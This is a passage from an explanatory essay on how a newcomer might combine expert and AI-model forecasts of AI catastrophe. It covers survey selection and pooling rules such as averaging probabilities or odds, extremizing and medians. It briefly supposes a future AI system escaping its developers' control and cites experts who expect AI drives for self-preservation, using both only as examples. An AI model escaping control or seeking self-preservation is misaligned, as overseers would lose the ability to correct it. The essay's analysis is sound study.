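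Reweighting made no meaningful difference to the results of the first three surveys. But those surveys covered topics like electricity use and working hours, and opinions about catastrophe may be more closely tied to the movement. Reweighting also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. An economist who spends 44 minutes on a survey about AI, the median time for the experts, may see the subject differently from a colleague of the same age and experience who deletes the invitation.

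Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked experts about the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity. Their median estimate, without assuming any particular speed of progress, was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The 2100 figure matches the researchers' 5% from 2023, but this is partly a coincidence, because the 2023 estimate was for extinction or disempowerment.

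Superforecasters on the panel gave lower probabilities than the experts for some outcomes, but not for the smaller disaster (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050). The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public, compared with the experts' 62%. Including superforecasters therefore may not lower a newcomer's combined estimate.

The institute first reported the panel's 23% figure as a probability, when it was a predicted vote share, which shows why it helps to read the question as well as the summary. One early summary also left out that the rapid scenario only had to be the best match of three. The institute corrected both the summary and the paper, though copies of the first version still circulate. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also objects that even the slow scenario has robots making coffee and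 loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no option that fit. None of this affects the catastrophe figures, which came from a different question.

### AI models as a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in which AI models make the forecasts. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. On 10 September 2026, the median of four models' answers put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models make new forecasts every week, which is presumably why Harford reported a different figure for 2050, under 5%.

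The institute picks the models by their score on an index of general capability and takes only one from each model family. This rule is sensible because a high score has no obvious connection with a high estimate of the risk. In September, however, the institute selected two models each from OpenAI and Anthropic, so any habit that one company trains into its models could count twice. The models can also find the same expert estimates online that a newcomer finds, so AIRO may partly repeat the other surveys. Its forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

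AIRO's figure for 2100 is more than twice the LEAP experts' 5%. But the models also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 19%, about twice the experts' 10%. Similarly, human forecasters in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. An estimate of AI risk may therefore reflect a forecaster's general outlook as well as what they think about AI.

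### Making the list

The table shows how people, or models, got into each group.

| Group | How they got in | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | a paper at one of six venues | extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | expertise, plus months of free time | extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | accuracy on short-range questions | extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
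| AI safety leaders, 2026 | a place at a summit on existential risk | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | citations, papers or a relevant job | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% |
| AIRO, 2026 | a capability score | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% |

The best groups to start with are those whose members were chosen for some reason other than their view of the risk. A simple check is whether someone with the opposite view could have got in by the same route. The 2023 survey went to researchers with papers at leading conferences, whether or not they feared AI, but few people who dismiss the risk attend a summit on existential risk. The study by Rosenberg and colleagues fails the check by design, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose its participants for their disagreement. The gap between the worried group and the skeptics shows how far apart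 two camps can be, but not how many people belong to each.

The safety leaders are still worth counting, because they have probably thought about the question more than anyone else in the table. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI seemed to give higher estimates. That might be because the arguments for those risks are good, or because worried people think about the risks more. If the arguments are good, leaving out specialists will make the combined estimate too low.

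The newcomer should therefore include several groups that are likely to be wrong in different ways. Adding groups with the same bias makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate. Many of the tournament's experts and many of LEAP's respondents had ties to effective altruism, and the summit's participants came from related communities, so these three groups are less independent than they look. The same institute also designed the tournament, LEAP and AIRO. A list of AI researchers, superforecasters and safety leaders is shorter but more varied, because each group has a different weakness. Many AI researchers have given the question little thought, superforecasters know more about forecasting than about AI, and safety leaders mostly chose their work because the risk worried them.

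The non-specialist also has to decide whether to give each person or each group an equal vote. If each person had one vote, the 655 researchers who answered the 100-year question would outvote the 59 safety leaders by eleven to one, simply because a survey can reach more people in a larger profession. Giving each group one vote avoids this, but it makes the choice of groups matter more.

The choice of groups matters a great deal. Setting aside differences between the events they were asked about, the average of the medians from safety leaders and AIRO is about 19%, while the average from the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters is 1.7%. Someone could give respectable reasons for choosing either pair. A frightened newcomer who looks at the results first will easily notice that superforecasters lack technical knowledge, while a calm one will notice that safety leaders are a self-selected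 group. Both observations are correct, so they are easy to use selectively. The remedy is to write down which groups to include or reject, and why, before looking at any of their numbers.

A newcomer who has already seen the numbers can check their choice of experts by imagining the numbers swapped. If superforecasters had said 25% and safety leaders 0.38%, would the newcomer still reject superforecasters for knowing too little about AI? If not, they objected to the number. They can also commit now to a list of whom to count in results that nobody has seen yet, such as the next round from AI Impacts or the next time LEAP asks about catastrophe.

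## Averaging the probabilities

The most obvious way to combine a list of estimates is linear pooling. If expert *i* gives the probability *p*ᵢ and has the weight *w*ᵢ, the pooled probability is

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

With equal weights this is the ordinary mean, so the 14.4% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is a linear pool of 655 answers. Each expert on the example panel has a weight of 0.2, which gives

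(1% + 3% + 10% + 20% + 95%) / 5 = 25.8%.

The average of 25.8% is higher than four of the five estimates. Expert E alone contributes 19 of the 25.8 percentage points, and the other four experts' estimates average 8.5%.

Making an extreme answer more extreme hardly changes the pool. If E moved from 95% to 99.99%, E's odds would rise from 19 to 1 to 9,999 to 1, but the pool would rise only to 26.8%. If A moved from 1% to one in a million, the pool would fall to 25.6%. An expert with a weight of 0.2 cannot shift the pool by more than 20 points, because every answer lies between 0 and 100%. This insensitivity to extra zeros and nines is reassuring if they are guesswork, but it is a drawback if A has good reasons for saying one in a million.

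### When one expert is right

Averaging is exactly right when exactly one of several possibilities holds and each expert gives the correct probability of the claim under a different one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and the two readings are equally likely, the chance that it is true is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. The weights are the probabilities of the two readings.

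Alex Mennen applies the same reasoning to experts in the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Suppose one expert has taken all the available information into account and is well calibrated, so that about a fifth of the events they give 20% happen, and the others have nothing useful to add. If you can't tell which expert this is, even after seeing everyone's numbers, your probability of catastrophe is the average of the estimates, each weighted by how likely you think its author is to be that expert. If the five experts in the example panel are equally likely candidates, this is the panel's plain average, 25.8%.

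The newcomer is in a similar position, because they can't tell which side has made the mistake. Some evidence also suggests that the experts disagree about the basic nature of AI, not just about details. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves. The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) links the tool view to low estimates of p(doom) and the agent view to high ones. A newcomer who can't choose between these views therefore has a probability of doom under each, and to average them needs only the probability that each view is correct.

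The resemblance is only partial. The camps overlap, since more than three quarters of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though only about 10% of the people contacted responded. An expert who says 10% may already be hedging between the two views. All five experts could also be wrong. Mennen's condition that nobody can tell from the numbers who is right is a strong one. A newcomer who suspects that anyone claiming 99.99% is overconfident should give that person's estimate less weight in the average.

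Averaging has another advantage, which does not depend on one expert being right. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) imagine a local official who knows nothing about the effects of a housing project and phones several experts. The official could use the estimates of one expert picked at random, or average them all. If the experts disagree at all, the average has a smaller squared error than the expected squared error of a random pick, whatever the truth turns out to be. These are the figures for the example panel, where the error is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (0 or 1).

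| Outcome | Expected error of a random expert | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.191 | 0.067 |
| Catastrophe | 0.675 | 0.551 |

The average is better by 0.124 in both rows, which is the variance of the five estimates. Elkin and Pettigrew also report that no other pooling rule can guarantee an improvement on a random pick. But improving on a random pick is a low bar, and if there is no catastrophe, each of experts A to D will have done better than the average. The result is most useful as an argument against the newcomer's original method of adopting the estimate of whichever expert the first headline quoted.

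### Splitting the outcome into parts

A newcomer may want separate probabilities for extinction, for disempowerment that people survive, and for neither. Exactly one of these must happen, so the three probabilities should add up to 100%. If each expert's figures add up to 100%, their averages will too. Averaging the log-odds, the main alternative, doesn't guarantee this.

Mennen shows this with three outcomes and three experts. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The average probability of each outcome is 33.3%, as it should be, since the example treats all three alike. Averaging the log-odds gives 32.5% for each, a total of 97.5%, although one of the three is certain to happen. It also gives 67.5% for "the first or the second outcome", although its figures for those two outcomes add up to 65%.

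The shortfall of 2.5 points is small because these experts nearly agree. It can be much larger when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. Here is a made-up case with one pessimist and one optimist, weighted equally.

| Outcome | Pessimist | Optimist | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 80% | 1% | 40.5% | 16.7% |
| Disempowerment without extinction | 15% | 1% | 8% | 4.1% |
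| Neither | 5% | 98% | 51.5% | 61.6% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82.4% |

An obvious fix is to scale up the last column until it totals 100%, which raises the probability of extinction from 16.7% to 20.3%. Mennen objects that the answer then depends on which other questions somebody asked. A newcomer who asked only about extinction would get 16.7%, even though the experts' views on extinction are the same in both cases.

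Averaging the probabilities avoids this problem because the pooled figure for an event depends only on what the experts said about that event. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) give the example of a committee that pools forecasts of snow, where nobody can change the figure for snow by adding hail to the agenda. They credit the statistician McConway with a 1981 proof that a pooling rule is immune to such changes if and only if its figure for each event depends only on the experts' figures for that event. If the rule must also return the experts' shared opinion when they all agree, and there are at least three possible outcomes, it must be a weighted average.

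But each expert's weight must be the same for every outcome, or the averaged probabilities may again not add up correctly. The newcomer therefore can't give a computer scientist more weight on extinction and a political scientist more weight on disempowerment, however sensible that seems.

One of Mennen's readers called the three-outcome example contrived, since averaging log-odds is consistent for a single yes-or-no question, where the pooled chances of catastrophe and of no catastrophe still add up to 100%. A newcomer who wants only one number can treat additivity as a minor advantage, but it is a stronger reason to average probabilities for someone who wants separate estimates for extinction and disempowerment.

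### Well-founded low estimates

Another of Mennen's readers objected that averaging can let one poor estimate outweigh many well-informed ones. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at one in 100 million, and a tenth person says one in ten, the average is about one in 100. That is a million times too high and makes the tickets seem worth buying. If the low estimates of AI risk are as well founded as those of the nine people, 25.8% is far too high.

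One reply to this objection keeps the same numbers but changes the question to the chance that, within a year, you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine people calculate one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks in a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Here the average of one in 100 is too low. Nobody could distinguish this case from the lottery using only the ten numbers. We reject the tenth person's answer about the lottery because we know how lotteries work, so we should give that person no weight.

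A tiny probability doesn't have to come from a lot of evidence, either. Mennen imagines two experts predicting the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert is claiming to know something special about the coin, while anyone who knew nothing about it could say one in a million.

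A non-specialist can't check the low estimates of AI risk the way they could check lottery odds. So the lottery example shows how averaging can mislead when some experts have solid knowledge, but it doesn't establish that optimists about AI have such knowledge.

### When new evidence arrives

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist start with equal weight, and by 2028 a serious incident occurs in which an AI system escapes its developers' control. The pessimist had put the chance of such an incident by then at 80%, and the chance of catastrophe if it happened at 90%. The optimist's figures were 20% and 10%.

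If the newcomer averages the experts' revised estimates, the answer is (90% + 10%) / 2 = 50%. But the newcomer could also have averaged the original estimates and then revised the average. The average chance of the incident was 50%, and the average chance of the incident followed by catastrophe was (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%) / 2 = 37%. Dividing 37% by 50% gives 74%, which is 24 points higher than the first answer, even though the experts and the evidence are the same.

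This is a general problem. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a 1964 theorem by Madansky, which says that with fixed weights the two procedures are guaranteed to agree only if one expert has all the weight. They reply that the weights should change. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert about horses, but Daniel thought it very likely that a horse called Sugar had won yesterday's race and Fang thought it very unlikely. Once they learn that she won, Daniel's opinion should get more weight in today's forecast. Raiffa showed that the two procedures agree if each expert's new weight is proportional to their old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the evidence.

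In the AI example, this changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.8 for the pessimist and 0.2 for the optimist, and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% is again 74%. If 2028 passed without an incident, the weights would be reversed. If one of the experts is assumed to be right, each expert's new weight is the revised probability that they are the one. The objection therefore applies to keeping the weights fixed, and a newcomer who averages should revisit them whenever events show that an expert predicted well or badly.

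### Averages that are too cautious

An average can be underconfident even when every expert is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average that combines two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning that it is less extreme than the evidence warrants.

Averaging can lose information when experts have different evidence. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, two AI models assess the same case, one from an image and the other from a text. Both start at 50% and, on independent evidence, both arrive at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Since the starting odds were even, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. The average stays at 80%, as though the second model had only repeated the first. *Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, gives a starker example. One person sees that the first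 of two coin tosses landed heads, and another sees that the second landed tails. Together they know the whole sequence, but given the starting probabilities in the example, each assigns it a probability of one third, so the average is also one third.

Averaging can still work when people have separate evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg also describe two people who each watch 100 different tosses of the same coin. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. If they average their probabilities that the next toss will be heads, they get about 50%, which is close to the estimate they would reach from all 200 tosses.

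AI experts read many of the same papers and know one another's arguments, so they are probably not much like people who have watched different coin tosses. Staff at AI companies do, however, see things that outsiders don't. Dietrich and List argue that when people share all their information and agree on a probability, the group should keep that probability. A more extreme one is justified only if the members have separate evidence.

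Even a newcomer who believed the experts' evidence was independent would struggle to correct the average, because the correction depends on where the experts started. Mennen gives the case of two experts who both arrive at 25% on independent evidence. Combining their evidence gives 10% if they both started at 50%, but 50% if they both started at 10%. There is no agreed starting probability for AI catastrophe, so the newcomer wouldn't know whether to adjust the average up or down.

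Ranjan and Gneiting's result also assumes calibrated forecasters. The 2022 review *Forecast combinations* cites 2004 work by Hora in which averaging improved calibration when the individual forecasters were overconfident. Nobody has measured how well calibrated AI experts are about extinction, but their estimates range from near zero to near certainty on largely shared evidence, which suggests that some are overconfident.

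Dietrich and List nevertheless conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as a way to track the truth. That would be a serious problem for a newcomer, who wants to know how dangerous AI is and has no duty to be fair to Yampolskiy or LeCun. But the average does track the truth when one expert is right and we don't know which, so how far their objection applies depends on how closely the AI debate resembles that case.

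Elkin and Pettigrew raise a further difficulty for people with no opinion of their own. Suppose you would adopt A's estimate if you heard only A, and E's if you heard only E. Then you can't coherently plan to adopt an average of the two after hearing both, unless you are sure they will agree. After hearing A, you would have to expect E's estimate to match A's on average, and after hearing E, you would have to expect A's to match E's. Both can be true only if A and E never differ. One way out is to not fully adopt a lone expert's estimate, since the first expert you hear is probably wrong if only one on a panel of five is right.

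### The weight behind a credence

In a weighted average, an expert such as E who estimates 95% contributes 0.95*w*, where *w* is the expert's weight. Nobody else can contribute less than zero, so the average can't fall below 0.95*w*. If E has an equal share in a panel of five, the average is at least 19%, even if the other four are certain that AI is safe. A newcomer who wants to include E and still end up at 5% must give E a weight of less than about 0.053.

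The same arithmetic also works in reverse, as in the earlier example with two experts. The other four experts on the example panel average 8.5%. If they share the remaining weight equally, a newcomer with credence *c* is giving E the weight *w* that satisfies

0.95*w* + 0.085(1 − *w*) = *c*, or *w* = (*c* − 0.085) / 0.865.

| Newcomer's credence | Weight on E | Weight on each of the others |
|---|---|---|
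| 10% | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| 25.8% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 48% | 13% |
| 75% | 77% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 94% | 1.4% |

To reach a 90% probability of catastrophe by averaging the five estimates, someone has to give E about 65 times the weight of each other expert. If they believe that exactly one of the five is right, they must be 94% sure that it is E. Someone who reaches 50% gives E nearly half the total weight, and someone who reaches 10% gives each of the other experts about 14 times the weight of E.

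For the newcomer at 90%, it matters little how the remaining weight is divided. E gets 93% of the weight if the rest all goes to D, the highest of the others, and 95% if it all goes to A. For the newcomer at 50%, E's weight varies more, from 40% to 52%.

No weighted average of the five experts' estimates can reach 97%, because every estimate is lower. Anyone who holds that credence is relying on something other than these experts.

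## Averaging the odds

Geometric pooling averages the experts' estimates as odds instead of probabilities. If expert *i* gives the odds *o*ᵢ and has the weight *w*ᵢ, the pooled odds are

*O* = *o*₁^*w*₁ × *o*₂^*w*₂ × … × *o*ₙ^*w*ₙ.

Taking logarithms turns this product into an ordinary weighted average of the log-odds:

ln *O* = *w*₁ ln *o*₁ + *w*₂ ln *o*₂ + … + *w*ₙ ln *o*ₙ.

The pooled probability is *O*/(1 + *O*). On the example panel, where each expert has a weight of 0.2, the average of the log-odds is

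(−4.595 − 3.476 − 2.197 − 1.386 + 2.944) / 5 = −1.742.

The odds are e^(−1.742) = 0.175, or about 1 to 5.7, and the probability is 0.175/1.175 = 14.9%. Averaging the same experts' probabilities with the same weights gave 25.8%.

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds is an easy mistake, and it gives 8.9%. The same calculation for the chance of no catastrophe gives 51.0%, so the two chances add up to only 60%. Dividing 8.9% by this total gives 14.9% again. Dietrich and List include this rescaling in their definition of the rule because it also works for questions with more than two outcomes.

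### Extreme answers

Averaging the odds gives more weight to estimates close to either 0% or 100% than averaging the probabilities does, and it treats both ends of the scale alike. Most published estimates of AI risk are below 50%, so averaging the odds usually gives the lower figure. If the five experts had instead said 99%, 97%, 90%, 80% and 5%, averaging their odds would give 85.1%, compared with 74.2% from averaging their probabilities.

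| Change to the panel | Averaging probabilities | Averaging odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 14.9% |
| E says 99.9% | 26.8% | 27.9% |
| E says 99.99% | 26.8% | 38.0% |
| E says 99.999999% | 26.8% | 79.5% |
| A says one in a million | 25.6% | 2.7% |

Yampolskiy has given all three of these higher figures for E at one time or another. The differences between them are negligible in an average of probabilities, but in an average of odds they determine whether the panel's combined estimate makes catastrophe unlikely or likely.

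Moving E's estimate closer to 100% also reduces the weight a newcomer must give E to justify a high probability of catastrophe. To reach 90% by averaging the panel's odds, they must give E 87% of the weight, close to the 94% needed when averaging probabilities. If E instead says 99.99%, they need to give E only 42% of the weight when averaging odds, but still 89% when averaging probabilities.

An answer of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so a single one fixes the pooled figure at that value whatever the other experts say. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the rule gives no result. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by admitting only experts who give every possibility some chance, but some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a probability of exactly zero.

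The newcomer should first check whether the expert meant the answer literally. According to a headline, LeCun has "zero concerns" about extinction, but when he gave a number it was under 0.01%, which leaves some room for doubt. If the expert hasn't given a more precise answer, the newcomer can cap the answers, for example by treating anything below 0.1% as 0.1% and anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. One of five equally weighted experts can then change the pooled odds by at most a factor of 16.

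If A says 0%, the panel's figure is 9.9% with a cap at 0.1% but 6.5% with a cap at 0.01%, so the newcomer should choose the cap before seeing its effect and use the same one near 0% and near 100%. A fairly tight cap seems reasonable for AI risk, since the last few zeros or nines in these estimates are rarely well supported.

### When everyone sees the same evidence

Averaging the odds with fixed weights gives the same answer whether the newcomer pools the estimates before or after new evidence arrives, as long as the experts agree on how strong the evidence is. Averaging the probabilities with fixed weights can give a different answer depending on the order.

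Suppose two equally weighted experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and 50%, or odds of 1/9 and 1. They then see a test result that both consider four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each expert should multiply their odds by four.

| Order | Averaging probabilities | Averaging odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update | 63% | 57% |
| Update first, then pool | 55% | 57% |

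If the experts update first, their odds become 4/9 and 4, and the geometric mean is 4/3, a probability of 57%. If the newcomer pools first, the pooled odds are 1/3, and multiplying them by four also gives 4/3. The results match because the weights add up to 1, so multiplying each expert's odds by four multiplies the pooled odds by four.

The property is called *external Bayesianity*, and in 1964 Madansky proposed it as a requirement for pooling rules. Dietrich and List point out that without this property, someone with news could influence the group's estimate by choosing when to release it.

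Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that geometric pooling is the only rule with this property, given certain regularity conditions. How strongly this supports geometric pooling depends heavily on those conditions. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all the rules that have the property. These include rules whose weights depend on the experts' estimates. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions that exclude such rules technical and not especially compelling.

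On a yes-or-no question, if the experts agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, it shifts all their log-odds by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same. A rule that gives less weight to experts whose log-odds are far from everyone else's is therefore also externally Bayesian, and so is taking the middle expert's figure. The newcomer can want this property and still give E very little weight in the example panel.

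External Bayesianity also doesn't apply when experts disagree about how strong the evidence is, as they do about much of the evidence on AI. When a model misbehaves in a test, a worried researcher may see a warning of disaster, while a skeptic may see a fault that testing caught in time.

Even when the experts agree about the evidence, a rule with fixed weights doesn't account for how well each of them predicted it. Suppose the test result had an 80% chance of appearing if catastrophe was coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The expert who put the risk of catastrophe at 50% would then have given the result a 50% chance, while the expert who put the risk at 10% would have given it only 26%, so the first expert should gain weight.

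### When some experts know more

Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* how log-odds relate to evidence. If experts start from the same probability and each receives some evidence, each expert's log-odds equal the starting log-odds plus a term for the strength of that evidence. Averaging their log-odds therefore gives the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence was of average strength.

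Averaging the odds is sensitive to strong evidence held by one person. Suppose an outsider puts the risk from a new AI system at 10%, while an insider who has tested it thoroughly says 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 5%, and would still do so if the tests had gone even better and the insider had said 0.01%. Averaging the odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

The example is persuasive partly because we know who the insider is. A newcomer who knew this too could give the insider more weight under either rule. But with only the two numbers, the newcomer can't tell whether the person who said 0.01% is an insider with excellent evidence or someone who just picked a round number.

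Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, in which two people each see one of two coin tosses, has a similar limitation. Geometric pooling correctly gives the true sequence, heads then tails, a probability of 100%, but only if each person states a probability for all four possible sequences. If they state only their probabilities for the true sequence, both say one third, and averaging the odds gives one third, as does averaging the probabilities. The newcomer likewise has only one number from each expert.

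A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated a case that suits averaging the odds better. The model works roughly like an election count, where the forecast starts at 50% and moves towards 0% or 100% as results come in. Each expert looks at the count once, at a random moment, and reports the current probability without knowing how many votes remain. Experts who look later know everything the earlier ones knew and more, and their forecasts tend to be more extreme. If one expert says 50% and another says 95%, the second probably looked later, so 95% is probably the best available estimate. Averaging the odds gives 81%, which is closer to 95% than the 72.5% from averaging the probabilities.

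In the simulation, averaging the odds did better across a wide range of settings, and its advantage grew as the forecasts became more volatile. Mennen objected that the simulated experts must be overconfident, but withdrew the objection after looking more closely at the model.

A and E on the example panel are probably not like two people watching the same count at different times. If they were, and both were calibrated, one of them would have looked just before a large reversal. A calibrated forecast of 95% later falls to 1% at most about one time in 20, and a forecast of 1% rises to 95% at most about one time in 95. It is more likely that A and E interpret the same evidence differently, or that at least one of them is badly calibrated.

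The starting point also matters. If the count had started at 5%, an expert at 3% would have learned very little, even though 3% is far from 50%. The reader who built the model admitted that anyone can invent a toy example that makes their preferred rule look good, and thought the choice between rules should depend on tests with real forecasts.

### Reckless estimates

One of Mennen's objections in *Average probabilities, not log odds* is that a single unreliable source can move an average of log-odds arbitrarily far, because log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. If E gave a figure with two more nines than Yampolskiy's highest, the example panel's average could rise above 90%, even though the other four experts all say 20% or less. A careless optimist can distort the average as much in the other direction. If A says one in a billion, the panel's figure falls to 0.7%. Capping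 the estimates limits this problem, but the result then depends partly on where the newcomer sets the caps.

Mennen also argues that probabilities are the right scale for decisions, because the expected harm from a danger is proportional to its probability. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%. Averaging their odds gives 0.1%. Now suppose the first expert had said 3% and the second had said one in a billion. The first change adds far more expected deaths than the second removes. Averaging the probabilities raises the result from 0.5% to 1.5%, but averaging the odds lowers it from 0.1% to about 0.0006%. It would be strange to put less effort into preventing a catastrophe after one of the two experts tripled their estimate.

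This objection is weaker when the low estimate comes from someone with very good evidence, as in the lottery example. Mennen's first objection, from the previous section, still applies, because the pooled odds for several separate outcomes may imply probabilities that don't add up to 100%.

### Extremizing

Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for people who share all their information and differ only in how they interpret it. Like averaging probabilities, it can be too cautious when people have separate evidence. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, two people watch different sets of 100 tosses of the same coin, and one sees 70 heads while the other sees 30. If they started with the same beliefs about the coin's bias, pooling their updated beliefs geometrically gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. That is the right proportion of heads, but they watched 200 tosses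 between them, so their evidence gets only half the weight it should.

*Extremizing* is meant to restore the missing strength. In its simplest form, it multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor *d* greater than 1. With *d* = 1.5, the example panel's log-odds go from −1.742 to −2.613, and its probability falls from 14.9% to 6.8%. If all five experts had started at 50% and then received completely separate evidence, the right factor would be 5, the number of experts, and the probability would be 0.016%, or about one in 6,000.

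A reader can't tell from the experts' numbers alone which factor is right. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters each see a toss land heads. Each gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same toss, the combined probability is also 2/3. If they saw different tosses, it is 4/5, the result of extremizing with a factor of 2.

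Neyman describes a similar pair who predict the next toss of a coin that could have any bias. Each sees one toss land heads and gives a probability of 2/3 that the next will too. If they saw different tosses, the right answer is 3/4, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. The right factor for two forecasts of 2/3 can therefore be 1, 1.6 or 2, depending on what the forecasters saw.

Satopää and colleagues give a general reason to extremize. In their model, a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve an average than to make it worse, unless all the forecasters have equal amounts of information. But they assume that every forecaster is calibrated and that the event had a 50% chance to begin with. They expect the best amount of extremizing to rise with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and to fall with collaboration, shared resources and the difficulty of the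 problem. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) similarly concludes that forecasts from a team working closely together need little extremizing, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot.

Extinction from AI is about as hard to forecast as anything, and the experts read many of the same papers. If their information overlaps heavily, extremizing counts the shared information more than once. In the earlier example, a test result multiplied both experts' odds by four. With *d* = 1.5, the same result would multiply the pooled odds by 4^1.5 = 8, as if there had been one and a half such results. Extremizing therefore gives up external Bayesianity, one of the main reasons for averaging the odds.

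Choosing a moderate factor doesn't fully solve the problem. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) considers experts who estimate a quantity when nobody knows whether their information is identical or completely separate. With five experts, no fixed factor guarantees more than 56% of the improvement possible from using all their information.

Neyman reports that extremizing has improved forecasts in practice, but also explains that the push should be away from the experts' starting probability, which need not be 50%. If the starting odds are *o*₀ and the pooled odds are *O*, the extremized log-odds are

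ln *o*₀ + *d* × (ln *O* − ln *o*₀).

For the example panel, a factor of 1.5 gives very different answers depending on where the experts began.

| Starting probability | Extremized estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 24.2% |
| 1% | 42.2% |

A newcomer who thinks the experts started at 50% would read the panel's 14.9% as evidence against catastrophe and lower it. One who thinks they started at 1%, perhaps because species rarely go extinct in any given century, would read it as evidence for catastrophe and nearly triple it. AI experts have no agreed starting probability, so extremizing could easily push the estimate in the wrong direction. Leaving the extremizing factor at 1 is safer unless there is good reason to believe both that the experts started from a particular probability and that their evidence is largely separate.

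## The median, and choosing between the rules

Averaging the example panel's probabilities gives 25.8%, and averaging its odds gives 14.9%. Expert E's estimate has a lot of influence on both figures, and a newcomer who suspects that E is wrong may prefer a rule that gives outliers less weight. The *median* is the middle estimate when all of them are put in order, which here is C's 10%. A *trimmed mean* leaves out the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest, which gives (3% + 10% + 20%) / 3 = 11%.

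If E says 99.999999%, the average of the odds rises to 79.5%, but the median and the trimmed mean don't change. They also don't change if A says exactly zero, so the newcomer doesn't have to cap extreme answers. The newcomer doesn't have to choose a scale for the median either, because C is in the middle whether we rank the experts by probability, odds or log-odds.

The drawback of the median is that it doesn't reflect how strongly a minority disagrees. If D also said 95%, two of the five experts would expect catastrophe, yet the median would still be 10%. The average of the odds would rise to 29.4%, the trimmed mean to 36% and the average of the probabilities to 40.8%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the same 655 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, and someone who saw only the median wouldn't know that a minority gave much higher answers.

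The median can also jump when a panel's membership changes. Suppose four experts say 2%, 3%, 80% and 90%. If a fifth says 1%, the median is 3%, but if the fifth says 95%, it is 80%. The average of the probabilities changes much less, from 35% to 54%. Some real panels are this divided. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited equal numbers of worried people and skeptics. If the two groups' estimates don't overlap, adding one skeptic would move the panel's median to the highest estimate among the skeptics, and adding one worried person would move it to the lowest among the worried.

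Weighting the experts doesn't remove the jump. The weighted median is the estimate of the expert whose weight takes the running total past one half, counting up from the lowest estimate. No choice of weights gives the example panel a median of 60%. If A to D share the remaining weight equally, the median jumps from 20% to 95% when E's weight rises from 49% to 51%.

Medians for separate outcomes may not add up to 100% either. In Mennen's example, three experts each favour a different outcome, and the median for every outcome is 25%. The total is therefore 75%, a much larger shortfall than averaging the log-odds gives.

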